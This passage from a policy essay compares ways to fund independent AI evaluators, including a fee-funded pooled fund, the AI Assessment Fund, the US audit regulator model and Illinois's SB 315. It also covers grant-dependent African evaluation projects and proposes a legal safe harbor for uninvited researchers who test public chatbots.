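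The administrator would pay each evaluator in stages, for example when it finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final assessment. Evaluators would have to hold the required certificates and follow the approved plan, or explain any changes to it. They would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

The fund would also keep a protected reserve to repeat evaluations, retest problems that a company said it had fixed, and respond to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto this work. An administrator could use the reserve to pay for an investigation like METR's into the Hugging Face incident without waiting for the developer to ask, though the evaluator would still need a legal right to see the company's records.

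This design would remove evaluators' main reason to write mild reports, since a developer with no say in an evaluator's next assignment couldn't reward leniency. But paying in stages rewards evaluators for following a plan rather than for being right. Gujarat paid for accuracy directly, whereas Kalkar and her co-authors rely on later quality reviews and the threat of losing a license.

A single fund would also put every evaluator that depended on it at risk at once if a legislature cut the fees or a new administration installed friendly administrators. Kalkar and her co-authors worry about political pressure too, and suggest that the designation body might be better outside government. They acknowledge that most of the institutions they describe don't exist yet.

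### Other ways to collect the money

Koivula and Tlaie suggested a simpler AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Leading companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators and move them to another company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could provide the initial money.

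If five companies joined, the fund would have between $50 million and $250 million a year. METR thought its main lines of work could use about $15 million in 2026, so even the lower figure would support three groups with that budget. The fund would grow with the industry, but it would shrink if companies stopped building data centers, even though their existing models would still need testing.

A company could leave this fund whenever it wanted, as Meta ended its partnership with American fact-checkers. Paying in advance would reduce the harm. Meta finances its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. The board still depends on Meta to add more money, but it can't lose all its funding at once.

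American financial auditing offers a model of compulsory funding, but the fees pay for oversight of auditors rather than for audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies. By law, public companies and brokers pay fees to support the board, which can take legal action against those that don't. Each public company still chooses its own auditor and pays for the audit.

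| | Fund proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | AI Assessment Fund | US audit regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies pay? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What sets the amount? | Expected workload | Capital spending on AI | Mainly the company's market value |
| What does the money buy? | Evaluations, retests, grants and administration | Evaluations | Inspection of auditors |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The fund's administrator | The fund | The company |

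Illinois has already adopted a small version of the regulator's model. From 2027, large frontier developers must share the state's cost of administering SB 315. The state will therefore have a list of developers and a way to bill them. It could later use both to collect money for the audits, which would be much easier than creating a fund from nothing.

Joint funding can last for decades. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry since 1980. Separate committees oversee and review its research to keep it independent of the sponsors. However, the institute mostly studies pollution in general, so its sponsors have less to fear from any one report than an AI developer has from an evaluation of its newest model.

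### What small groups would gain and lose

A pooled fund would help a small evaluator because it would no longer have to court developers. But the rules that make evaluators trustworthy cost money to follow. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to have certified staff, secure systems, documented procedures and regular outside reviews.

Suppose all this costs $300,000 a year. A five-person group would spend 24% of its $1.25 million budget on it, while a consultancy with a $100 million evaluation business would spend 0.3%. Some costs would rise with size, but a large firm would still have a considerable advantage.

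Payment in stages creates another difficulty for small evaluators. The same five-person group spends a little over $100,000 a month, so if its first payment arrived four months after it started work, it would need more than $400,000 in savings to take the job. Accenture could easily cover its costs while it waited. The fund could fix this at little cost by paying part of the price at the start.

The Illinois law may also favor large firms. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accounting firms know well, and must have experience "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety. A large firm could therefore sign the contract and hire a small group of specialists to do the technical work. The specialists would get paid, but the large firm would deal with the developer and sign the report, so the specialists might lose control over its contents.

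These worries have good answers. Kalkar and her co-authors would let a small IVO meet the quality rules with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. They would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so a group that tested only AI tutors wouldn't need to prove it could assess hacking. Part of the fund would go to grants for training, shared methods and new entrants. Small groups could also form a consortium, with one member responsible for the result.

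None of these arrangements pays for tracking companies uninvited. Audit fees pay for audits that a law requires or an administrator assigns, and nobody would assign Zach Stein-Perlman to score seven companies on preparations they hadn't promised to make. A fund could set aside money for trackers, but then an official body would choose which of the industry's critics to support, and donors are probably better suited to that. If companies paid for the testing that donors now finance, donors could support more trackers.

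The audit laws could still make tracking cheaper. Illinois will require large developers to publish changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. A tracker could use software to find changes that Stein-Perlman had to look for manually. The AI Incident Database will gain less, because companies' incident reports to the state are exempt from Illinois's public records law. The state will publish only combined, anonymous information, starting in 2029.

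### Project grants and permanent teams

Most small evaluators depend on project grants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, all of which ran on temporary resources such as research grants and free computing credits. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing and had to apply for each separately.

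Short-term money can still pay for good work. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used a foundation grant to buy about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips for a speech recognition study. Sunbird had full control of its methods and results, and the study was one of only two projects the researchers rated as highly independent. But a benchmark is useful for tracking AI only if someone keeps running it on new models, and none of the five benchmarking projects documented any computing access beyond its current project.

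None of the twelve projects had a documented permanent team with its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in two of them, had the team and the mandate but no documented computing power of its own. In a 2025 exercise with other countries' institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tests on fraud and phishing, but the exercise's leaders ran them, and Kenya has no documented right to rerun them.

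Adan and colleagues conclude that project funding is "poorly suited" to sustaining permanent capacity. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that grants can never sustain such capacity. They relied on public documents, didn't have a representative sample, and didn't compare the projects they studied with others that had long-term funding. Epoch AI, however, has operated on grants since 2022 because one donor kept renewing them and let it spend most of the money as it liked.

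The length of a grant matters partly because people take time to become useful and start looking for other jobs before the money runs out. Suppose a new employee spends the first three months learning the work and the last three looking for another job. A one-year grant then pays for six months of settled work, half the total, while a three-year grant pays for 30 months, or 83%.

Adan and her co-authors want governments and international bodies to fund institutions for several years at a time, and developers to offer multiyear, renewable access to their models. The pooled fund's new-entrant grants would be time-limited, so they would do more to help a group start than to help it last. The fund could instead pay qualified groups a modest yearly sum to keep their staff and systems ready, plus a fee for each evaluation.

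### Legal protection for uninvited research

An uninvited researcher who tries to make a public chatbot give dangerous answers may be breaking its terms of use. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, as in Facebook's disputes with the Ad Observatory and AlgorithmWatch. Adan and colleagues cite a call for a safe harbor, a guarantee that researchers won't be punished for doing this work in good faith.

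A safe harbor should protect researchers from both lawsuits and account closures. In return, researchers could agree to avoid other people's private data and to report dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing them. Criminals might claim to be researchers, so developers would still need to be able to stop an attack in progress. But they should have to give a reason and allow an appeal to somebody outside the company, because a developer that alone decided who counts as a researcher could exclude its critics.

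None of the four American schemes appears to include such a guarantee. SB 315 protects employees who handle safety risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention outside researchers, or employees who speak to an outside evaluator, so it wouldn't cover conversations like those between OpenAI's staff and METR.

A legal safe harbor would cost taxpayers very little, and it would help people who will never be paid through audit fees. It wouldn't get them into a developer's offices or let them test an unreleased model, but it might have allowed AlgorithmWatch to continue its Instagram project.
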